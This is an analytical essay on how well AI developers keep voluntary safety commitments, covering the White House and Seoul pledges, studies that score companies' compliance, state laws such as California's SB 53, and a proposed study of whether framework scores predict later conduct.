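The rules on notice have become looser. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day. Canada had to give the other members of the Kyoto Protocol a year's notice before withdrawing. A similar delay would give a developer's staff and critics time to object, and would stop the company from escaping a requirement it was about to face. It would also keep a harmful rule in force for a year, so a developer might reasonably exempt changes that make the policy stricter.

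With version 3.0, Anthropic offered two things in exchange, risk reports published every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. It says the goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will "strive to avoid" lowering them simply because it has failed to meet them. This is a vague promise about how it will change the goals. Because Anthropic keeps its old goals online, outsiders can at least compare them with the new ones.

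### Counting weakened promises

Amendments can greatly change the apparent compliance rate. Suppose parties make 100 exact promises and 100 vague ones. Of the exact promises, they keep 60 as written, openly break 10, weaken 25 and then comply with the weaker text, and withdraw 5. Of the vague promises, they keep 75, break 20, weaken 4 and withdraw 1.

| Treatment of changed promises | Exact promises kept | Vague promises kept |
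|---|---|---|
| Apply the current text | 85 of 95 (89%) | 79 of 99 (80%) |
| Leave them out | 60 of 70 (86%) | 75 of 95 (79%) |
| Count them as broken | 60 of 100 (60%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

Exact promises look better than vague ones if a researcher judges promises by their current wording, and worse if the researcher counts every weakened or withdrawn promise as broken. Reporting kept, broken and changed promises separately is more informative. The exact promises would then be reported as 60 kept, 10 broken and 30 changed, and the vague ones as 75 kept, 20 broken and 5 changed.

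Counting every change as a breach is too harsh for conditional commitments. If a company promises to act when a model reaches a threshold, and withdraws the promise before any model does, the company has neither kept nor broken the promise. If 12 of the 30 exact promises that changed were withdrawn this way, excluding them would make the share kept 60 out of 88, or 68%. Judging promises by their current text is too lenient, because a company could earn a perfect record by amending every promise just before it came due.

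Counting changed promises separately from kept and broken ones still doesn't treat exact and vague promises equally, because an amendment leaves a record and a reinterpretation usually doesn't. Suppose parties kept 25 of the 75 vague promises they seemed to keep only by loosening their own reading of them. If those count as changes too, parties kept 50 vague promises as they first understood them, compared with 60 exact ones. A researcher could detect this only by knowing how the party understood the words at the start. A developer that promises "adequate testing" could publish a few worked examples with the promise, such as whether two days of testing would be adequate for a model that can write malicious software. If it later released such a model after two days of testing, readers could compare that decision with the example.

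## The White House and Seoul AI commitments, provision by provision

AI companies signed one set of commitments with the White House, starting in July 2023, and another at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A company can't rewrite either text as it can its own safety policy, because it agreed the text with a government and more than a dozen other companies. The signatories of each text made much the same promises in the same words, and some of those promises are far more exact than others. Comparing provisions within one text therefore avoids part of the selection problem, because no company could choose exact wording for the promises it meant to keep and vague wording for the rest.

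### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight commitments. They cover testing, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change. None of them sets a date or an amount, but the wording still varies a lot:

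- Companies will limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Anyone with the access records and the job descriptions could check this.
- They will establish a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal the weights. An inspector could find out whether the programme exists, but would have to decide what "robust" means.
- They will "work toward information sharing" with each other and with governments. A single meeting might count.
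- They "commit generally" to several aims, including "protecting children", with no indication of what that involves.

### How researchers scored sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an extract from the text. They scored each of the 16 companies yes or no on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks and press reports.

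Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the rest. Ambiguous wording was one of the main causes of disagreement. If both scorers awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would have agreed on half the cases by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was roughly 0.5, compared with 0.69 on the same scale for the coders of the Inter-American Court's orders.

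The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

These scores measure compliance, not the effect of the commitments. The researchers searched for anything the companies had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first of them signed, and some of the evidence is older. Salesforce earned its point on protecting children for a task force described in a 2019 source. Meta earned points for a climate partnership and a free course, both described on pages from 2022.

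The scores also leave out everything since 2024. Companies had done particularly badly on the security of model weights, but by December 2025, METR found provisions on it in 11 of the 12 published safety frameworks. These included the frameworks of Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, three companies that had scored zero on this commitment. But a framework is a further promise, so this doesn't show that the weights are any safer.

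### Sorting the provisions by wording

Sorting the 30 indicators by how specific they are gives a rough idea of whether the more exact provisions did better. The sort below is only illustrative, because other people might place some indicators differently. An indicator is specific if the White House text names something a company either has or lacks, such as a test, programme, tool, report, access rule or forum membership. It is general if the text gives only an aim or a broad kind of activity.

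The numbers show how many of the 16 companies earned each point. A number after a plus sign shows how many more passed by default because the researchers decided the duty didn't apply to them. Red-teaming means trying to make a model do something harmful.

| Commitment | Specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal red-teaming (7); red-teaming with outside experts (8); coverage of every listed risk (2) | |
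| Information sharing | Join a forum on safety standards (16) | Share information with companies (9); share it with governments (2); forum shares information on risks (7) |
| Weight security | Insider-threat programme (1+1); access limited by job (3+1) | "Appropriately secure" environment (4+1) |
| Reports of flaws | New bounty or prize (4); AI included in existing bounty (7) | |
| Watermarking | Audio (5+9); images and video (7+8); detection tools (7+8) | Work with industry on standards (7+8) |
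| Public reporting | Capabilities (16); limitations (12); appropriate uses (12); inappropriate uses (15); safety evaluations (5); risks to society (7); results of adversarial tests (5) | |
| Research on risks to society | | Safety research (12); children (11); privacy (10); empowered trust and safety teams (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | | Support useful AI research (9); support education and training (8); help citizens understand AI (0) |

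One of the nine points for sharing information with other companies went to Scale AI, although the written explanation of its score denies it the point. That is too small an error to affect the comparison:

| Indicators included | Specific provisions met | General provisions met |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 58% | 47% |
| Without default passes | 53% | 44% |
| Also without public reporting | 45% | 44% |

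The specific provisions initially lead by 11 points, partly because of watermarking, where companies scored 92%, the highest for any commitment. Of the 59 points they earned there, 33 were awarded by default. Anthropic, for instance, earned all four points because its models didn't produce sound or images. Companies with something to watermark still scored 84%.

Most of the remaining lead comes from public reporting, the only commitment that requires companies to publish what they do. A company that keeps it therefore produces the evidence that Wang and colleagues were looking for. Without these seven indicators, the specific and general provisions did equally well.

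A stricter classification would move six indicators containing words such as "robust", "significant" and "detailed" from the specific group to the general one. With the same exclusions, the specific group would then score 51% and the general group 42%. But that gap depends entirely on the commitment to join a forum, which all 16 companies met by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Without that commitment, the general group scores slightly higher.

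The same companies accepted all seven reporting duties in one provision, and the wording hardly varies from one duty to the next. Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good advertising. All but Apple listed forbidden uses, which presumably helps to protect a company if a customer misuses its product. Only five published the results of adversarial tests, which can embarrass the company and help attackers. The drawbacks of reporting each item seem to explain this difference much better than the wording does.

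### Why some concrete duties scored so badly

The commitment on weight security contains some of the more concrete duties in the text, and it had the lowest score of the eight. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, while the body gives 22.9%. The higher figure includes three default passes for Palantir, which the researchers didn't consider a developer of frontier models. Companies earned 11 of 48 points with those passes and 8 without them. The lower figure fits the company scores in the body, where Palantir is among the 11 companies with zero.

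Neither figure shows that companies left their weights unprotected, because a company that protected them without disclosing it would also score zero. Companies had never promised to publish their defences, and doing so could help thieves. IBM, for example, sells this kind of protection to its customers but didn't disclose whether it used it for its own models. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could undermine security, but they point out that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators.

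The low score for bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws, is better evidence of broken promises. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has one has every reason to publicise it. But the average score of 34% is too harsh. The text lets a company set up a bounty, contest or prize "or" include its AI systems in an existing bounty programme, and the study scored these options as separate duties. Inflection set up a new programme and lost a point because it had no older one to extend, while Google extended its old programme and lost a point for not creating a new one. Both seem to have done what they promised. If either option is enough, 8 of the 16 companies kept this promise.

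Half is still a poor result for a fairly clear duty that takes little effort. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had found a similar weakness in 2024, when she asked the first seven signatories what they had done. The six that replied reported progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing and on reports from outsiders. She asked the companies directly, so their failure to publish can't fully explain the gap.

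A list can also make a duty easier to fail. Under the text, companies should give "significant attention" in red-teaming to each of five groups of risks, from biological weapons to bias, where relevant to the model. The researchers required evidence on all five. Google lost the point because its report didn't cover the effects of a model's use of tools, and Microsoft because its tests didn't include self-replication. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed. If the companies had committed to "thorough testing" instead, most of those with a red team could probably have claimed success.

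### How the vague duties came to be scored

Wang and colleagues had to define "protecting children" before they could score it. They passed a company if it worked with organisations that fight child sexual abuse material or made its own AI harder to misuse for child exploitation. Eleven companies passed. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined child protection. Meta passed because it partnered with two such organisations, although the researchers noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

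They were much stricter about the promise to help citizens understand AI. To pass, a company needed a lasting programme that covered AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and no company passed. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for public education about AI, but they denied OpenAI the point because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. Some companies would surely have passed a more lenient test, like the one for protecting children.

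The number of companies that met each vague duty ranges from 0 to 15, partly because the researchers replaced the vague words with fairly exact criteria before scoring, and some criteria were more demanding than others. The criteria also affected the results for some of the specific duties. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety evaluations, but none got the point because their evaluations didn't cover severe risks such as biological weapons. If any safety evaluation had been enough, 10 companies would have passed instead of 5.

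Eight of the companies published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments as they interpreted them. Meta claimed to have shared information with governments and other companies by publishing it, while the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. The White House text doesn't specify whether publishing counts as sharing.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what would count as evidence of reaching it. The difficulties they ran into are a good argument for this, since with exact wording, outsiders and companies wouldn't have had to invent the standard afterwards. But their scores don't show that companies would have kept exact promises more often.

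### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments include one duty with a deadline. Sixteen companies, nine of which had also signed the White House text, agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. The quotation is from AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

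An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the companies that have published frameworks, includes ten of the sixteen, counting a draft from xAI. It gives no publication dates, but it must predate mid-April 2025, when OpenAI replaced the version of its framework listed there. The Midas Project (2025) graded the companies nine days after the deadline and gave six of them an F. Six companies also have no framework on METR's list, so the other ten had probably published by the time of the grading.

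Four more companies joined later. The UK government added new signatories to its official page on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so it may be unfair to call any of these four late. In the table, "by the deadline" means "probably by the deadline", for the reasons above. The last two rows follow METR's later version of the list.

| Framework | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
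|---|---|---|
| By the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
| After the deadline | xAI (final version) | Nvidia |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung | |
| None | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

METR's count was still twelve in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and none of the six original signatories that missed it had caught up. Little appears to have changed since, at least for Mistral, whose safety framework got an F from the Future of Life Institute in summer 2026.

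Even this duty has borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If those count, 12 of the 16 companies published something. If a draft isn't enough, only 9 did so on time. The Midas Project found that only 6 companies had delivered every component of the promise, including the thresholds. Meta and xAI were among those that had published a document but fallen short. Between 38% and 75% of the companies therefore kept the promise on time, depending on what a framework has to contain.

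The deadline probably influenced some companies. Meta released its framework and Google released a new version of its own shortly before the summit. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so they had met the deadline before they agreed to it.

### Thresholds, halting and transparency

The rest of the Seoul text is harder to check. Companies must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable", and according to a note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. In the extreme, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. This obligation is as strong as any in either text, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own remaining risk.

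Outsiders can at least count which frameworks contain such provisions. Among the original 16 signatories, METR's survey of December 2025 gives these totals:

| Provision in the company's framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Any published framework | 10 |
| Thresholds based on capabilities | 8 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 6 |

The total for thresholds may be slightly too low, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk. The halting provisions fit the pattern in the White House scores. Holding back a finished model is less burdensome than stopping development, and more companies promised to do it. Anthropic has since replaced its general promise to pause with narrower ones.

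These are counts of what companies wrote, and the wording is often loose. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft was vague deliberately, defending qualitative thresholds in its framework as more flexible while the science is still developing. Meta's framework limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google warned in its own that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other companies did. Both companies met the duty to publish a framework, but it is doubtful whether these clauses are compatible with the firm promise in the Seoul text.

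The transparency provision lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies judge this balance themselves, so a breach would be very hard to prove. They also commit to explaining how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in assessing their models. This is easy to check, but it doesn't require them to change how they assess models, because a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

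### Which companies kept their promises

Which company made the commitment predicts the results much better than the wording does. The six highest White House scores belong to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. All six also published a framework by the Seoul deadline, compared with only four of the other ten original Seoul signatories.

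Nine companies were among the original signatories of both texts. Seven of them published a framework on time, and those seven had averaged 70% on the White House commitments. The two that didn't, IBM and Inflection, had averaged 45%. So the companies that met an exact deadline had also done better, on average, on mostly undated promises. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if some companies are more willing or able to keep promises of either kind.

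Membership of the forum can't explain the whole gap. It earned each member two points directly, because the researchers accepted it as proof of information sharing, but leaving out the two indicators involved narrows the gap only from 34 points to about 30. The forum's published guidance on meeting such commitments may also have helped, but Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, after much of the period covered by the scores had passed.

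The companies that signed the White House text in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. The early group also consists of the six forum members and Inflection, which scored only 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

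Size doesn't fully explain the scores either. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, but so are Apple and Nvidia, which scored 13% and 50%. Anthropic and OpenAI were far smaller and scored highest. The six leaders all compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, and both texts were written with those models in mind. These companies already had staff who test models and write reports about them, so each promise took them less work to keep. A company like Adobe or Salesforce would have had to start some of this work from nothing, for models that few people considered dangerous.

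## What a bindingness score says about future conduct

Two hypothetical AI developers, Alder and Birch, publish safety frameworks, and a rating organisation gives each text a bindingness score. Alder promises that if a model correctly answers 60% of a named set of questions about biological weapons, Alder's head of security will move the model's weights to isolated servers within 14 days. Its framework scores 80 out of 100. Birch promises only to take "appropriate steps" to protect dangerous models, and its framework scores 20.

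A reader might conclude that Alder is more sincere, that outsiders would notice if it broke its promise, or that its exact wording will make it behave better. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and the score supports some much better than others.

### Sincerity, detection and effect

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 70% of sincere firms and 20% of insincere ones wrote exact promises, so an exact promise raised the probability that a firm was sincere from 60% to 84%. If AI developers behave like those firms, a reader should trust Alder more than Birch, but nobody has measured these shares for AI developers.

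The score also affects how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose each developer had a 60% chance of keeping its promise, and nobody has reported a breach. If outsiders would have detected 90% of Alder's breaches and 20% of Birch's, the chance that the promise was kept is now 94% for Alder and 65% for Birch. But Alder's servers are inside its own buildings, so outsiders might have had only a 10% chance of finding out that the weights never moved. In that case, Alder's clean record would raise the probability only from 60% to about 63%. Someone who rates only the text can't tell whether 94% or 63% is closer to the truth.

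The score says almost nothing about whether the exact wording changes Alder's conduct, because that depends on what Alder would do under Birch's text. Alder may already have kept all its weights on isolated servers for years. A customer choosing between the two developers doesn't need to know whether the wording matters, but a regulator considering whether to make Birch adopt it does. Birch's score would rise to 80 the day it adopted the wording, even if it never bought the servers.

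### When high scores are rewarded

If customers or regulators favour developers with high scores, insincere firms have a reason to write exact promises too. The table keeps the other numbers from the 1,000 firms and assumes that wording has no effect on conduct.

| Insincere firms that write exact promises | Exact promises kept | Vague promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 52% |
| 45% | 72% | 57% |
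| 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 62% | 79% |

Once insincere firms write exact promises as often as sincere ones do, the score no longer helps predict a firm's conduct. If they write them more often, perhaps because they have more need to reassure the public, a high score is evidence that a firm is insincere.

Raters generally want companies to be rewarded for good scores. The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes its index will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This pressure could improve conduct if the index measures conduct, but the easiest way to improve a score for text is to write better text. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve developers had written on each criterion. It could do this largely by copying. Stelling and colleagues also published their reasoning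 and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores, and they accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputation.

### Whether anyone has tested the ratings

There appears to be no published test of whether developers with higher framework scores later kept more of their commitments.

Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, and warn that this may underrate a company with strong practices it hasn't written down and overrate one that doesn't follow through. Their example of the latter is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document that reports a model's test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation they offer is that such companies face less pressure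 to carry out what they write. They leave the link between strong commitments and actual practice to future research.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than written commitments. Only four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, and its grades for risk assessment are meant to reflect what companies have done. The two sets of grades largely agree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades for frameworks and share the best grade for risk assessment, while DeepSeek and Mistral fail both. But reviewers from one panel gave all these grades at the same time, mostly using public information, so the agreement doesn't show that frameworks predict later conduct. The Institute also can't independently verify what companies report. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for frameworks largely because of the Chinese rules they operate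 under, although neither company has published a framework.

The Institute itself calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It announced its previous index under a similar headline, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Even if every company falls short, though, those with more firmly worded commitments might fall short by less.

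The scores for the White House commitments allow a rough comparison between companies' conduct and their frameworks, but the conduct was scored first. The six companies that had done best on those commitments by the end of 2024 averaged 24% in Stelling and colleagues' later rating of frameworks. Nvidia and Cohere, the only other companies with both scores, averaged 12%. Companies with better records may therefore write firmer frameworks, but eight companies is a very small sample, and testing whether firmer frameworks predict better conduct would require data on conduct after the frameworks were written.

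### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), these developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

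A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's Attorney General can sue, but private parties can't sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the framework duty covers.

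No fine under SB 53 appears to be on the public record, even after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Fortune (2026) reported. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). SB 53 does not include the third-party audits that were in his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed.

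New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must register with the state, maintain and publish a framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state office will oversee developers and that a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks.

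An earlier version of the Act required developers to state requirements specifically enough for others to readily determine whether the developer had followed them, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which was written before the final amendments. The legislature revised the Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it may no longer include this duty.

### Liability as a reason to write exact promises, or to avoid them

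Liability can make exact promises more credible by making them expensive for firms that don't intend to keep them. Suppose an exact promise wins a developer $5 million in contracts, outsiders detect 90% of breaches of exact promises, and nobody can prove a breach of a vague one. An insincere firm that breaks 70% of its promises has a 63% chance of being caught, so it loses money on average by making an exact promise if the fine exceeds about $8 million. A sincere firm that breaks 10% has a 9% chance of being caught, so it loses money only if the fine exceeds about $56 million.

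With a fine of $20 million, therefore, only sincere firms would make exact promises, and a high score would be excellent evidence of sincerity. At $1 million, insincere firms would make them too, and at $60 million no firm would. SB 53 caps fines per violation, so several violations could add up to a serious penalty, but it isn't clear how a court would count them.

The opposing argument is that developers will respond by writing fewer exact promises. Anthropic's three-day testing delay was a breach only because its policy set an exact interval. A cautious lawyer would advise even a company that intends to test on time to promise only "regular" tests. Stelling and colleagues reply that exposure to liability is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a good reason for the public to want exact text, but it gives developers no reason to write it.

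So far the evidence doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Zhu compared three revisions of frameworks published before SB 53 took effect with five published afterwards. In the earlier group, 78% of the traced changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72% in the later group. This doesn't suggest that the law caused a retreat, but eight revisions are too few to rule that out. Some exact wording disappeared before the law took effect. In 2025, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold for AI research, which had given "2x" the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, with one that mentioned only "historical rates".

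Developers can also keep separate documents for the law and for the public. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and, since December 2025, a Frontier Compliance Framework whose section on updates closely follows the language of SB 53. Zhu found that Anthropic moved the policy's commitments on security audits into the framework in version 3.0 of the policy, and didn't mention the move in its account of the changes. Stelling and colleagues had scored the policy because it was more comprehensive. If a court applied SB 53 only to the framework, their score would be for a document the state couldn't enforce.

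Lawmakers could instead require every developer to be exact, as New York's earlier text seemed to do. Exact wording would no longer distinguish sincere developers from others, but it would make breaches easier to prove. Suppose 70% of both kinds of firm write exact promises, as in the third row of the table, and enforcement makes insincere firms keep 50% of their exact promises instead of 30%. Firms would then keep 74% of exact promises and 66% of vague ones. The score would predict conduct again, this time because exact wording had led insincere firms to keep more of their promises.

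### How to read a score

A total score hides too much to be useful on its own. It is better to pick the promise that matters most and check five things:

1. Depth. Find out what the developer was already doing. If Alder's weights were on isolated servers before it made the promise, keeping it shows little.
2. Observability. Ask who outside the company could see a breach. SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models, but the bill exempts these from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary.
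3. Amendment history. Compare the old and new texts directly, because developers' own accounts failed to fully identify 64% of the material changes Zhu examined. Also check which version the rater scored. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.
4. Outside verification. Check what an auditor may examine. The reviews promised in version 2.2 covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that Anthropic had written a report without judging whether its safeguards worked.
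5. The cost of keeping the promise. Estimate what the developer would lose by complying when the promise comes due. Jonas Schuett has argued that the high cost of pausing development encourages superficial compliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

These checks can reverse the ranking. Suppose Alder lets nobody inspect its servers and has twice loosened its threshold shortly before a release. Birch has never changed its vague promise, and an independent laboratory inspects its security every year and publishes the results. A reader would have good reason to trust Birch more, despite its score of 20.

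### A study that could test prediction

Illinois will soon make such a study easier. From 1 January 2028, its Senate Bill 315 requires independent auditors to check each year whether large developers follow their frameworks, with redacted summaries for the public, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

Researchers could save every framework in force on that date and follow the developers until the end of 2029. They would count each occasion when a commitment comes due as one case, such as a promise of outside testing when a particular model is released. Commitments with no identifiable occasion would go into a separate group. Before anyone knew the outcomes, coders would score each commitment for precision and obligation, with company names removed, and would record its depth, cost and observability separately.

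A different team, which hadn't seen the scores, would then judge each occasion against the saved text and count kept, broken, changed and unresolved commitments separately. The result would be inconclusive if treating the unresolved commitments differently changed whether exact or vague ones were better kept.

The researchers would mainly compare forecasts based only on the developer's past record and how burdensome the commitment is to keep with forecasts that also use the bindingness score. If the score has predictive value, adding it should make the forecasts more accurate for developers whose outcomes the researchers hadn't used to build them. For instance, they could build the forecasts from eleven developers, test them on the twelfth, and repeat this, leaving out a different developer each time.

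They should also compare exact and vague commitments within the same company, to allow for selection. Total scores for frameworks would be much less informative. With twelve developers, the correlation between score and compliance would have to be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Individual commitments would provide hundreds of cases, but those from the same company aren't independent, so the margin of error would have to allow for that.

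The researchers would need to repeat the test after a few years, because developers may learn what raters and regulators reward. Even a successful forecast wouldn't show that wording changes conduct. To test that, a developer could take twenty similarly demanding minor commitments, choose ten at random to word exactly, and have an outside auditor check all twenty against the same private list of what the company meant to do.
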